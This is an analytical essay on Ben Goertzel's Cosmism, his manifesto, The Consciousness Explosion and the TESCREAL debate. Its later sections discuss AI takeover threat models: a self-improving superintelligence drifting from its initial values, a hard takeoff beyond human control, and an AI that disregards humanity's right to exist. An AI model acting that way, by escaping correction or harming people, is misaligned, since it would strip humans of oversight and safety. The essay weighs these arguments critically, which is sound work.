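# Ben Goertzel's Cosmism: A Cosmist Manifesto, The Consciousness Explosion and the ASI Alliance

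## Ben Goertzel and the meaning of Cosmism

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across domains at least as well as a human. Cosmism is his name for a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos, which he set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). In it he welcomes superhuman machines and expects some people to merge with them. In 2024 he published *The Consciousness Explosion*, written with Gabriel Axel Montes, and helped found the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, a federation of AI projects that use blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies.

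### Goertzel's work on AI

Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1990. In the late 1990s he led Webmind, a New York company that tried to build a general intelligence and closed in 2001. He later became director of research at the Singularity Institute for AI, a non-profit concerned with the promise and dangers of superhuman machines, and chairman of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. By 2010 he had left both posts, though he still sat on the Humanity+ board.

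Goertzel's main technical project is OpenCog, an open-source AI framework that first appeared in 2008. It stores knowledge in a network whose nodes and links have scores for how likely they are to be true and how much attention they deserve. Several algorithms, including logical inference and a form of simulated evolution, work on the same network, and Goertzel hopes that general intelligence will emerge from their interaction. Hanson Robotics, where he was chief scientist, used parts of OpenCog in its humanoid robot Sophia. Sophia also relied on scripts and a chat system, and many AI researchers considered it a publicity stunt. Goertzel now heads SingularityNET, which he founded to distribute AI over a blockchain.

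In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel writes that he did "not quite" invent the term, although people often credit him with it. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the working title *Real AI*. Goertzel thought that title too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", and Springer published the book under that title in 2005. Some years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could do a human's work in essentially any industrial or military operation. Goertzel spread the term through the book and through the annual AGI conference, which began in 2008 and which he has helped to steer.

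Goertzel only moderately likes the term "artificial general intelligence", because "artificial" suggests a mere tool, no real system is fully "general", and nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means. The vagueness matters more now than it did in 2005. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally believed AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang then announced that it had arrived. The AGI Society, which is behind the AGI conference, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. Even a fixed test leaves room for argument. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

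Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every respect. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence advances so fast that humans can no longer follow or lead. Some people now use the word more loosely. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity and Why Does Sam Altman Say We Are* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has declared that humanity is already in the singularity. In 2010 Goertzel used it to mean a particular event that might or might not happen. Mind uploading means moving or copying a human mind from the brain to another substrate, such as a computer. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits.

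### The Russian Cosmists

Goertzel borrowed the word "Cosmism". Mikhail Epstein's 2021 entry *Cosmism*, in the encyclopedia Filosofia, defines the Russian original as "a philosophy of active evolutionism", which holds that the human mind can and must transform the laws of nature. Most accounts begin with Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian who considered death an insult to humanity. His "common task" was to resurrect everyone who had ever died.

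Fedorov meant this literally, as Young (2013) stresses in *Navigating Spaceship Earth*. He believed that all matter contains particles of dead ancestors and that science must learn to restore whole persons from them. Some particles have drifted away from the earth, so people must go into space to gather them. Sons and daughters would resurrect their parents, who would resurrect their own parents, and so on back to Adam and Eve. Other worlds would provide room for them all. Fedorov considered this a moral duty that everyone owed to the dead, and he regarded comfort and sexual pleasure as distractions from it.

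Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a schoolteacher whose mathematical work on rocket flight helped found astronautics. He too wanted humanity to settle space, but he saw death quite differently. He was a panpsychist, meaning he thought everything has some form of awareness, and he believed that every atom is alive. In his view, an organism is a temporary association of atoms, which live on when it falls apart, so humanity doesn't need to work to achieve immortality. Tsiolkovsky also thought that atoms prefer to live in the most perfect organisms, and he used this idea to argue that humanity should practice eugenics by cultivating superior forms of life and disposing of inferior ones.

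Scholars disagree about whether these men belong to one movement. They did not think of themselves as a school, and Young finds their common themes only in retrospect. Alexandrov, in *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*, dates the grouping to the late 1960s, when participants in memorial readings for Tsiolkovsky first identified it. He also rejects the usual view of Fedorov as the ancestor of the whole movement, because Tsiolkovsky and other leading figures did not accept the doctrine of resurrection. The personal connection between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky is also uncertain. Young says Fedorov taught the teenage Tsiolkovsky in the Moscow library. But B. N. Vorobev, a biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well, reported in 1940 that, according to the family, Tsiolkovsky learned of Fedorov's philosophy from magazine articles as an adult.

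The manifesto's two-page history of the word "Cosmism" quotes Wikipedia for both of its main examples. Goertzel writes that the term seems to have originated with the Russian Cosmists in the mid-1800s, but "Russian cosmism" probably first appeared in print as the name of a movement in 1970, about a century later. He names Tsiolkovsky and leaves out Fedorov. *No Man's Space*, an e-flux essay on the Russian movement, criticizes the manifesto for placing Russian cosmism within "pseudoscientific futurology". Goertzel does not claim to be a historian of the movement, and he warns on his first page that he will largely ignore the particulars of earlier uses of the word.

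Goertzel still sympathizes with the Russians. In *What Is Cosmism?*, Goertzel (2009) replied to a reader's comment on the blog draft that he hoped they would largely agree with him if they knew modern science. Tsiolkovsky might have agreed, at least about living matter and the settlement of space. Fedorov would have been harder to persuade, because his common task is a duty to God and the dead that binds everyone, while Goertzel starts from enjoyment and leaves each person free to adopt the philosophy or not.

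### De Garis and the builders of gods

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher and a friend of Goertzel, gave the word a narrower and darker meaning. He was using it by August 1997, when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised his interview with *Wired*. De Garis's fullest short statement is *The Artilect War*, a paper for the 2008 AGI conference. It predicts that the century's dominant political question will be whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects of godlike power.

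De Garis bases his case for their power on arithmetic. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 10⁴ connections that signal at most about 10 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. A computer the size of an asteroid that stored one bit on each atom could reach 10⁵² bits per second, or 10³⁶ times as many. These figures measure raw processing, and he grants that neuroscientists would still have to work out how to turn it into intelligence.

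De Garis expects humanity to split over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" want to build them. "Terrans" want to stop them, because machines so far superior to humans might come to see us as pests and exterminate us. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. The Cosmists accept the danger because they see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being and treat the work as a kind of religion. De Garis forecasts that the Terrans will strike first and that the war will kill billions. He bases that number on a curve extended through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is weak grounds for a prediction. He calls himself highly ambivalent about building artilects, and when he asks his audiences whether to do it despite the risk, they usually divide about evenly.

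In the manifesto, Goertzel describes this usage as "generally harmonious" with his own, though not identical. He wrote in the comments on his blog that he and de Garis agree on most things, but that he does not accept the prediction of a world war. They also differ in a way Goertzel does not mention. De Garis separates Cosmists, who would build gods, from Cyborgs, who would become them. Goertzel wants to do both, so he fits both groups equally well.

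### From blog to book

Goertzel had been part of futurist circles since the late 1990s, and he complains in his preface that their books explained coming technologies but not what these would mean for mind and reality. In mid-2009 he wrote a few pages of notes on that question. They grew into a series of blog entries, which he drafted in a few 18-hour days and revised over the following months. Readers' comments influenced the text. When one reader objected that transhumanists offered little to artistic and spiritual people, Goertzel added chapters on art and on the ecosystem. In the spring of 2010 another urged him to balance his hopes with a realistic view of the dangers, including that of a small group using intelligent machines to enslave or kill everyone else. Humanity+ Press published the book that summer.

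On the first page of A Cosmist Manifesto, Goertzel defines Cosmism as a practical philosophy of "enthusiastically and thoroughly exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos", which includes inner life and society as well as the world outside. "Practical" means it should guide daily life as well as describe the world. A Cosmist pursues joy, growth and freedom for all beings (choice replaces freedom later in the book), keeps trying to understand the universe from different perspectives, and treats every belief as open to revision. Goertzel does not think anyone could prove such an outlook correct. He recommends it because he expects the prevailing world-views to "fail terribly as guides" once technology has remade human life. He accepts that more advanced minds may one day find Cosmism as silly as every other philosophy of "legacy humans", his term for people who remain biologically human.

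Goertzel chose the name Cosmism "basically for lack of a better one". "Transhumanism" and "posthumanism" put humanity at the centre, which felt wrong to him in a book about the cosmos. Transhumanists also tended to concentrate on nearer prospects such as smart drugs and artificial organs, and had little to say about panpsychism or the possibility of a universal mind. He thought their movement covered too many world-views to be one itself. He found "Singularitarianism", the movement that works towards a beneficial Singularity, too narrow because it depends on a single event, whereas he thought most of his points would hold even if change came gradually.

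Goertzel describes these as differences of emphasis and dismisses finer distinctions as work for future sociologists with too much time. Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist, also saw Cosmism as part of transhumanism rather than a rival creed. He had resigned from the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2008 because he found the organisation too moderate. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, called the manifesto "a transhumanist book" and welcomed it as a return to the radical visions of the 1990s. Cosmism in this sense is an ambitious form of transhumanism that adds a metaphysics.

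### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

Prisco had a hand in the book as well. He had posted a "mini-manifesto" to the mailing list of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group of like-minded futurists, and Goertzel edited and slightly extended it to make the "Ten Cosmist Convictions" near the front of the manifesto. In brief, they run:

1. Humans will merge with technology. Some will stay human with far more options, and others will grow into new forms of intelligence.
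2. We will develop sentient AI and mind uploading, which will allow an indefinite lifespan to those who choose it. Some uploaded people will merge with each other and with AIs.
3. We will spread to the stars, and meet and merge with other species.
4. We will make virtual worlds that can support sentient beings, and the line between physical and synthetic reality will vanish.
5. We will develop "spacetime engineering" and a scientific "future magic" far beyond present understanding.
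6. With these we will achieve most of what religions promise. One day we will even bring back the dead, by "copying them to the future".
7. Intelligent beings will come to shape the cosmos more than anything else does, and will direct its course on purpose.
8. Technology will drastically reduce scarcity, and new systems of self-regulation will keep the creation of minds from exhausting the cosmos.
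9. New ethical systems will emerge, on principles that include the spread of joy, growth and freedom.
10. All these changes will improve the experience of humans and their successors beyond anything open to legacy humans.

The sixth of the ten comes closest to Fedorov, as a reader noticed on the blog, although Goertzel and Prisco offer resurrection as a distant possibility and Fedorov demanded it as a duty. Goertzel thought the ten were almost obvious to people with the right mindset. He added 27 "meatier" principles of his own, which he did not expect every Cosmist to accept.

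Nearly every item on the list contains the word "will", which Prisco explained in a note expresses an intention and does not mean that any of this is inevitable. He wrote that he and his fellow futurists wanted these things, felt confident of achieving them, and would try as hard as they could. De Garis had combined the two senses, arguing that artilects are inevitable because people will choose to build them. Prisco's reading works well for the convictions about things that people might make, such as uploads or virtual worlds, but not for all ten. Nobody can intend that there be other species among the stars to meet. The appeal of the other nine convictions depends on the tenth, that the changes will turn out to be good for those who live through them, and intending this does not settle whether it will happen.

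## A Cosmist Manifesto (2010): minds, values and human survival

### Patterns and awareness

Goertzel builds the manifesto on patternism, which he presents as the view that it is often useful to think of minds and things as patterns. He defines a pattern as a "representation as something simpler". For example, "write 01 five hundred times" is a pattern in a string of a thousand alternating digits, because the instruction is much shorter than the string. Goertzel accepts that different minds will judge simplicity differently, so he sees nothing objective about whether one thing is a pattern in another.

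Goertzel describes a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system. The self is only a part of the mind, a picture that the mind habitually forms of itself and tends to mistake for the whole. Parts of the self also lie outside the body, in other people's brains and in familiar places, so Goertzel expects that ten years alone on a desert island would destroy much of his own.

Patterns describe how a mind is organised but not what it is like to have one. To account for this experience, Goertzel draws on the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who divided reality into First (raw being), Second (the impact of one thing on another) and Third (relationship). Patterns are a kind of Third, and Goertzel identifies raw awareness with First. Since everything can be viewed as First, he holds that everything has some awareness, a panpsychist view he shares with Tsiolkovsky. A human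 has far more complex patterns than a rock, and he sees reflective consciousness as the form awareness takes in systems that complex.

He gives little argument for this. He calls panpsychism the only view of awareness free of complex contradictions, and says it is obvious to anyone in the right state of consciousness. Philosophers who study panpsychism would dispute the first claim because of a well-known difficulty called the combination problem. If every particle in a brain has some awareness of its own, it is unclear why the result is one person's experience and not billions of tiny ones. Goertzel's nearest answer is that some parts of the brain are more closely coupled than others. That may explain how information comes together, but not why there is a single experience of it.

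Goertzel became a little more careful between the draft and the book. The January 2010 draft, *Some Cosmist Principles* (Goertzel, 2010), says that everything has a form of "awareness", and the book adds "or at least 'proto-awareness'". The draft also presents a universal mind as a result of panpsychism. The book drops the words "as a result" and leaves the universal mind as a separate conjecture, which is an improvement, since a whole need not be aware just because its parts are.

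Goertzel also sees hints of a universal mind in psychic phenomena such as precognition. He thought it was a toss-up whether these exist until he read Damien Broderick's *Outside the Gates of Science*, which moved him to "90-10 in favor". Going from even odds to nine to one means treating the evidence as nine times likelier if psychic powers exist than if they don't. A reader who starts at a million to one against and gives the evidence the same weight ends at about 111,000 to one against. Most scientists start out sceptical because the powers have no known mechanism and the experiments have not replicated reliably. For some of them, this chapter is enough to discount the manifesto, although Goertzel's values and his case for uploading don't depend on psychic phenomena.

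### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel names three values that he thinks matter beyond any one culture or species, and he defines two of them in terms of patterns. Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones. The old patterns have to expand and improve, so discarding them and starting again does not count.

Goertzel defines joy as the feeling of increasing unity, an idea he takes from Paulhan, a psychologist of about a century earlier who described happiness as the feeling of increasing order. A mind looks for certain patterns in its experience, and when one appears, the mind and the experience become more unified. Pain, on this view, is the feeling of order breaking down. Since joy depends on an increase, a constant level of unity cannot sustain it, and Goertzel points to lottery winners, who are ecstatic for a while but end up no happier than anyone else. The definition is loose,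 since sorting a year's receipts increases order but gives most people no joy. Goertzel grants that there is much more to human joy than this.

Choice is the only one of the three values that requires individuals, since a cosmos could have joy and growth without any separate minds in it. Goertzel doesn't believe in free will in the usual sense, so he borrows a weaker notion, "natural autonomy", from the philosopher Henrik Walter. Roughly, an action is a person's own if a slight difference in the person could have changed it, if they can understand how it came about, and if they identify with it.

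The three values go back to an earlier essay, *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004), which explains more clearly than the manifesto why Goertzel needs all of them. He starts with the goal of maximising happiness, but objects that a universe consisting of one endless wave of pleasure, with no minds or life as we know them, might achieve it. He therefore adds growth, which rules out a constant state of bliss. But a universe devoted to joy and growth would probably not keep humans, who are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". So he adds choice, to protect humans from being replaced by something happier, and calls the result Voluntary Joyous Growth.

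Valuing choice gives humans limited protection. Goertzel says that joy, growth and choice can conflict and need weighting, but he doesn't supply the weights. In an invented example, one future scores 9 for joy, 9 for growth and 2 for choice, and another scores 6, 6 and 9. With equal weights, the second wins by 7 to about 6.7. If choice counts half as much as each of the others, the first wins by 7.6 to 6.6. When two beings want incompatible things, the essay sides with the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth in the universe. Under that rule, choice has no weight of its own in the cases where people most need it, and a human in conflict with a much happier and faster-growing mind would always lose.

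### Obsoleting the dilemma

The manifesto does not repeat that rule. Its main advice for hard cases is to "obsolete the dilemma" by changing the technology or the point of view so that the choice no longer arises. Abortion, for example, sets a woman's choice against the life of a fetus. Better birth control would make that conflict rarer, as would a way to remove an embryo safely and grow it in a laboratory. Meat grown from cells would let people eat steak without killing a cow. Goertzel admits feeling some guilt for not sending 80% of his income to starving children in Africa, and he expects technology that ends scarcity to remove that dilemma too.

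This is good advice where a conflict comes from a practical limitation. Nobody wants the cow to die as an end in itself, so another source of steak gives both sides what they want. But a child who is starving now can't wait for technology to end scarcity. Until it does, somebody has to decide, and Goertzel concedes that Cosmism has no trick for drawing the line between right and wrong in such cases.

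The method is harder to apply when the three values conflict. Goertzel's example is a mind that could improve very fast if it gave up any sense of remaining the same person. Growth favours the new patterns but also requires that old ones continue. He leaves the decision to each mind and hopes for a way, "not yet apparent", to make the dilemma obsolete. Elsewhere he says that it may be impossible to maximise all three values at once. If so, some conflicts will remain however good the technology gets, and settling them requires weighting the values, which he never did.

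### Uploading and the problem of two Bobs

Goertzel relies on patternism most heavily in his case for uploading. His example is a man called Bob Jones, who is the same mind at 4:15 in the afternoon as he was at 4:14 because the patterns that make up his mind are still there. A good enough upload would have those patterns too, so Goertzel concludes that the uploaded Bob is the same mind as the original, in the same sense that Bob is the same from one minute to the next.

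Between 4:14 and 4:15 Bob keeps both his patterns and the same living brain, which works without a break. Ordinary life therefore can't show which of the two makes him the same mind. An upload would keep the patterns but not the brain. Goertzel assumes that the patterns make him the same mind, but he introduces patternism only as an "often-useful way to model the universe", and a model can be useful without settling who survives. If observers can disagree about whether a pattern is present, they can also disagree about whether Bob is present.

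Goertzel answers part of the worry with a gradual upload, in which a digital simulation takes over from the brain one neuron at a time. Bob's stream of thought never stops, and no finished copy ever replaces him. Goertzel also considers a weaker kind of upload, a computer mind built from Bob's writings and videos of him. He guesses that it could capture Bob's essence, but he calls it inferior because it would not necessarily feel like a continuation of Bob's earlier thoughts. Even a perfect copy of Bob's brain might not stay Bob for long, because human minds depend on human bodies. A mind running on a desktop computer might quickly become something that is no longer human. Goertzel proposes giving it a new body that feels like the old one but doesn't decay.

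A mind that lives long enough will change anyway. Goertzel imagines living a billion years and changing by 1% a year. If each year's change is spread evenly across the mind, 0.99^*n* of the original is left after *n* years. That is roughly half after 69 years, 1% after 458, and less than one part in 20,000 after a thousand. If the changes always fell on original parts, nothing of the original would be left after a century, but a core protected from change could last indefinitely.

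Goertzel thinks that such a person can still survive if the change is smooth and the self feels at each stage that it is preserving itself. The change therefore cannot be too fast. If technology instantly gave someone the mind they would have had after ten years of studying mathematics, he writes, it would be more like suicide followed by replacement with a superior being. This is surprisingly strict for someone who would accept an upload. The improved mathematician might share most of the old mind's patterns, so Goertzel evidently wants continuity as well as similarity. Scanning Bob's brain and starting a copy elsewhere preserves the patterns very well but may not preserve continuity.

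The best-known objection to views of this kind is that memories and character could be duplicated. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised it in the 1950s, long before anyone discussed uploading in these terms. He imagined a man named Charles who wakes up with all the memories and character of Guy Fawkes. The same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert, and they can't both be Guy Fawkes, since they would then be the same person. Williams concluded that having Fawkes's memories and character would not be enough to make Charles Guy Fawkes, even if no one else had them.

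Uploading makes this a practical problem. Suppose a scan leaves Bob unharmed and his copy wakes up in a computer. Both have Bob's patterns, but within a minute they are having different experiences. If both are Bob, then they are one person, even though one can be in pain while the other is not. Goertzel comes close to this problem when he notes that uploading the same mind into several substrates could split one stream of awareness into many, and asks, "And why not?"

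Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gave the best answer available to a patternist. He agreed that two people can't both be identical to Bob, but argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future continues Bob's memories, intentions and character in the right way, whether or not that person is identical to Bob. Two people can do that as well as one, so a man who divides into two has not died, even if neither is strictly him. This view suits Goertzel, who already regards the self as something the mind constructs. But he would have to give up the claim that an upload is the same mind as Bob in the ordinary sense, because ordinary Bob has only one successor at 4:15.

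The answer is also hard to accept from the original Bob's point of view. If he leaves the scanner and learns he has a week to live, the copy may raise his children and finish his work, but he will not be there to see it. Parfit thought this was about as good as ordinary survival. Many people would disagree, and patternism alone gives them no reason to change their minds. The neuron-by-neuron method avoids the problem unless someone saves the discarded neurons and reassembles them.

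### The case for superhuman AI

Goertzel considers superhuman AI more important than any other technology on the way. In 2010 he thought it would almost certainly come this century, perhaps within a few decades and conceivably within one. He had in mind AGI that would learn like a child and then keep developing past the level of an adult. If all went well, it would help people overcome death, disease and scarcity.

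Goertzel acknowledges that people might get much of that help from narrower AI systems that remain tools. His further reason for building superhuman minds is that it would be good for the minds themselves, which would experience joy and growth beyond anything humans are capable of. He thinks helping them come into existence has intrinsic value, just as helping other people does. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a person who needs help already exists and will suffer without it, while a mind that nobody builds isn't deprived of anything. Philosophers disagree about whether creating a happy being does good in the way that making an existing one happy does, and Goertzel takes a side without arguing for it.

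He also admits that we cannot know what superhuman AI would mean for us. He expects its makers to understand it quite well at first, but it would then improve itself in ways that humans can't follow. He still concludes, "Design it with proper values in mind, then bring it on". He is more cautious in the chapter on building "gods", where he says that we could no more predict what a god would do than a cockroach could predict a war or an election. He warns against rushing in and says that we need much more serious study to know whether building a god is the best thing to do.

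The two attitudes are compatible if the AI keeps its initial values as it modifies itself. Otherwise, good initial design guarantees nothing about a mind that has rewritten itself many times. The manifesto gives no argument that the AI would keep those values. Goertzel gave fuller reasons for expecting kindness from such a mind later, in *The Consciousness Explosion*.

### Whether humanity should survive

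Goertzel begins the chapter "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?" by answering no, because forcibly abolishing humans would violate the value of choice. He wants people to transform themselves only if they wish to, though he expects most will. He thinks those who decline should be left alone, as long as they don't diminish the joy, growth and choice of others.

He then imagines a choice between a static, depressing, fascist world that humans dominate and a joyful, growing, free world without them, and he prefers the second. He thinks humans matter as sentient beings and complex systems of patterns but are not uniquely important, and that if their persistence "violently contradicted higher, broader values, then the values would win".

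Many people who care about humanity might also choose the second world, because Goertzel describes the first as so bad. A harder test would compare a happy human world with a somewhat happier one without humans. Joy and growth favour the world without humans, and only choice counts against creating it by force. The manifesto doesn't say whether choice would outweigh the other two.

Goertzel thinks a conflict of this kind is extremely unlikely, mainly because humans will be too weak to disturb the joy and growth of far more powerful minds. That gives such minds a reason not to fight us, but it is a poor reason to expect them to look after us, since we would also be too weak to defend ourselves. Humans have destroyed the habitats of many animals that posed no threat to them because they wanted the land.

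When someone asked Goertzel whether he would stop his work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he answered that such a path was probably "suboptimal" and that a better one could be found. He is obsoleting the dilemma again, and he avoids the question of what to do if nobody finds the better path. He says more directly that any lasting guarantee of human welfare after a Singularity would be "bloody hard to come by". He thinks it is more feasible to nearly guarantee a peaceful "controlled ascent" for people who want to become more than human gradually. People who want to stay as they are, whose choice he has promised to respect, would have less assurance.

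### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, include Cosmism in what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (an early, optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they trace much of the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they write that the old eugenicists' prejudices persist in the movement for AGI and argue that nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI for safety. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes the link as a second wave of eugenics, which seeks to improve humanity through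 new technology rather than by controlling who has children, as the first did.

Globaia's digest of the paper presents Cosmism as the most expansive of the seven ideologies and Goertzel as its leading figure. Most of its passages from him come from the Ten Cosmist Convictions, according to which humans will merge with technology, upload themselves, roam the universe and develop "future magic". The passages show how large his ambitions are, but none concerns breeding or inferior people.

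The charge of eugenics is weakest where it implies coercion. Eugenicists had people sterilised against their will, whereas Goertzel explicitly rejects forcing anyone to change. The charge is stronger as a criticism of how he ranks lives. He values minds for their joy and growth, expects humans to rank far behind on both, and would not let those who remain human hold the others back. The extinction chapter supports this criticism better than the Convictions do.

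James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier form of the critique in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory that ties very different philosophies to a cabal of Silicon Valley elites, and they called for a left-wing futurism rather than a rejection of all futurism. They were still arguing against the acronym TESCREAL in late 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative and defines Cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism. Brennan adds that someone can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. Globaia notes in the critics' defence that their claim is about the ideologies behind the race for AGI, and that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of them.

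Goertzel's own writing supports part of the grouping. In 2010 he listed four of its seven members together (Cosmism, Singularitarianism, extropianism and transhumanism) and said that the important thing was the network of ideas they had in common. This doesn't show that the network descends from Anglo-American eugenics, and Cosmism has a closer connection to eugenics through Tsiolkovsky. The manifesto quotes a description of Tsiolkovsky's hopes for "the perfection of the human race" but leaves out his proposal to dispose of inferior forms of life.

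## The Consciousness Explosion (2024) and the case for a benevolent superintelligence

### An Experiential Singularity

In *The Consciousness Explosion*, Goertzel and Montes (2024) returned to the manifesto's themes at much greater length. Humanity+ Press published the 784-page paperback in May 2024, with a foreword credited to the robot Sophia. Montes is a neuroscientist and musician who researches and practises the development of consciousness.

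The book's title echoes "intelligence explosion", the term the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965 for what would follow if machines could design better machines. According to the publisher's description, the Singularity will be an "Experiential Singularity" as well as a technological one, which suggests that superintelligent machines will transform both what minds experience and what they can do. On this view, humanity must rapidly develop its compassion, ethics and consciousness along with its technology if it is to survive and prosper.

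An earlier chapter, *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence* (Montes and Goertzel, 2020), helps explain the connection. It describes a "mindplex", a group of humans, AIs or both in which each member has its own consciousness and the group as a whole has one too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and now a leading opponent of the race to AGI, supplied the word when Goertzel wanted a name for something between a mind and a society. Montes and Goertzel propose designing a global mindplex around what people learn about the mind in unusual states of consciousness, and running it on blockchains. If people build such a mind, teach it and perhaps join it, their compassion could affect how it turns out.

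Much of Goertzel's underlying philosophy had not changed since 2010. On The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 330 Worldviews*, released in January 2026, he discussed patterns, Peirce's categories, panpsychism, psychic phenomena and uploading, all of which are in the manifesto. The manifesto already recommended exploring one's inner life as part of a good way to live, but by 2024 Goertzel was presenting inner development as something humanity needs to come through the Singularity well.

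Goertzel expects human-level AI around 2029, five years after the book came out, which leaves little time for humanity to change. Religions have taught compassion for more than two thousand years with mixed results, so such a rapid change seems unlikely. The programme looks more feasible if only the people who build and train the first AGI need to change.

### Reasons to expect kindness

In 2010 Goertzel admitted that nobody could predict what a superintelligence would do. In interviews since the book, he has given several reasons to expect it to be kind, though he doesn't think any of them guarantees that it will be.

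One argument for a benevolent superintelligence starts from the idea that cooperation is efficient. Agents that trust each other and share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents that compete and hide things. AIs could also share far more than people can, because they could exchange parts of their minds directly. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Goertzel concluded that superintelligences would probably form a well-coordinated mindplex. This conclusion is about how superintelligences would treat each other, and it covers humans only if the mindplex includes them or already cares about them.

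Goertzel also has an intuitive sense, which he described to Rutt, that consciousness is fundamentally joyful and compassionate. The argument would roughly be that everything has some awareness, so a superintelligence will too, and that awareness is fundamentally compassionate, as some people report from meditation or psychedelics. A mind far greater than ours would be more in touch with this compassion than we are, so it would be kind. The claim that a greater mind would be more in touch with compassion has the least support. If panpsychism is true, torturers share the same basic awareness as everyone else, and it hasn't made them kind. The reports also come from members of a highly social species, and may reflect human brains more than awareness in general.

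Goertzel relies most on an argument about upbringing. He said in the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* in 2025 that written rules can't capture human values, because what the rules mean depends on unstated assumptions. His example is *The Humanoids*, a Jack Williamson novel in which robots built to protect people from harm take away people's tools and drug anyone who is unhappy. Children learn values mainly by doing things with adults who live by them, and stated principles help by summing up what a child has already absorbed. Goertzel infers that people can raise an AI in much the same way, by making compassion one of its main goals and then working with it on projects that help others.

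Goertzel told Shapira that his own three adult children are pretty nice people. But evolution had already prepared their brains for affection, shame and empathy. A crocodile raised in the same home would not turn out the same way. When Shapira raised this objection, Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion has to be there first. He thinks engineers can build it in and that this is no harder than other major engineering projects, though many safety researchers would disagree.

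Finally, Goertzel expects an AI's values to be more coherent than ours. As an example of human inconsistency, he says he gives money to poor people he meets in Africa, but gives less when he is back home near Seattle, where he might buy a musical keyboard instead. He doesn't want to freeze an AI's values, though, because he thinks a growing mind would find ways around them, as humans got around the goal of reproduction by inventing birth control. He would instead give it the goal of changing its values slowly and thoughtfully, in close connection with changes in human values.

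Goertzel describes this connection as high "mutual information", a measure of how much you can learn about one thing by knowing another. It can be high whether or not the two agree. If an AI wanted the exact opposite of whatever humans wanted, anyone who knew our values could work out its values perfectly, so the mutual information would be as high as possible. Coherence has a similar weakness, since a mind can be both perfectly consistent and cruel.

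### The Scary Idea

Goertzel has argued with safety researchers since 2000, when Yudkowsky visited Webmind to persuade its staff to stop building AGI or at least think hard about its dangers. His best-known early reply is the 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, the institute that Hughes directs, also published. The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four premises:

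1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly move away from them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it, a process known as a "hard takeoff".
4. Unless its design is provably friendly, an AI that does this will probably not respect humans' right to exist.

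Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He found the first premise fairly plausible and the others much less so. He took the fact that human values have changed throughout history as a sign that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after gradual progress to the level of a highly intelligent human. He had no strong view on whether the result would be good. He mainly objected that his opponents moved from "possible" to "highly likely" without a careful argument.

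Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would need a precise definition of safety, which nobody has, and it would depend on the laws of physics as currently understood. His own GOLEM design might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

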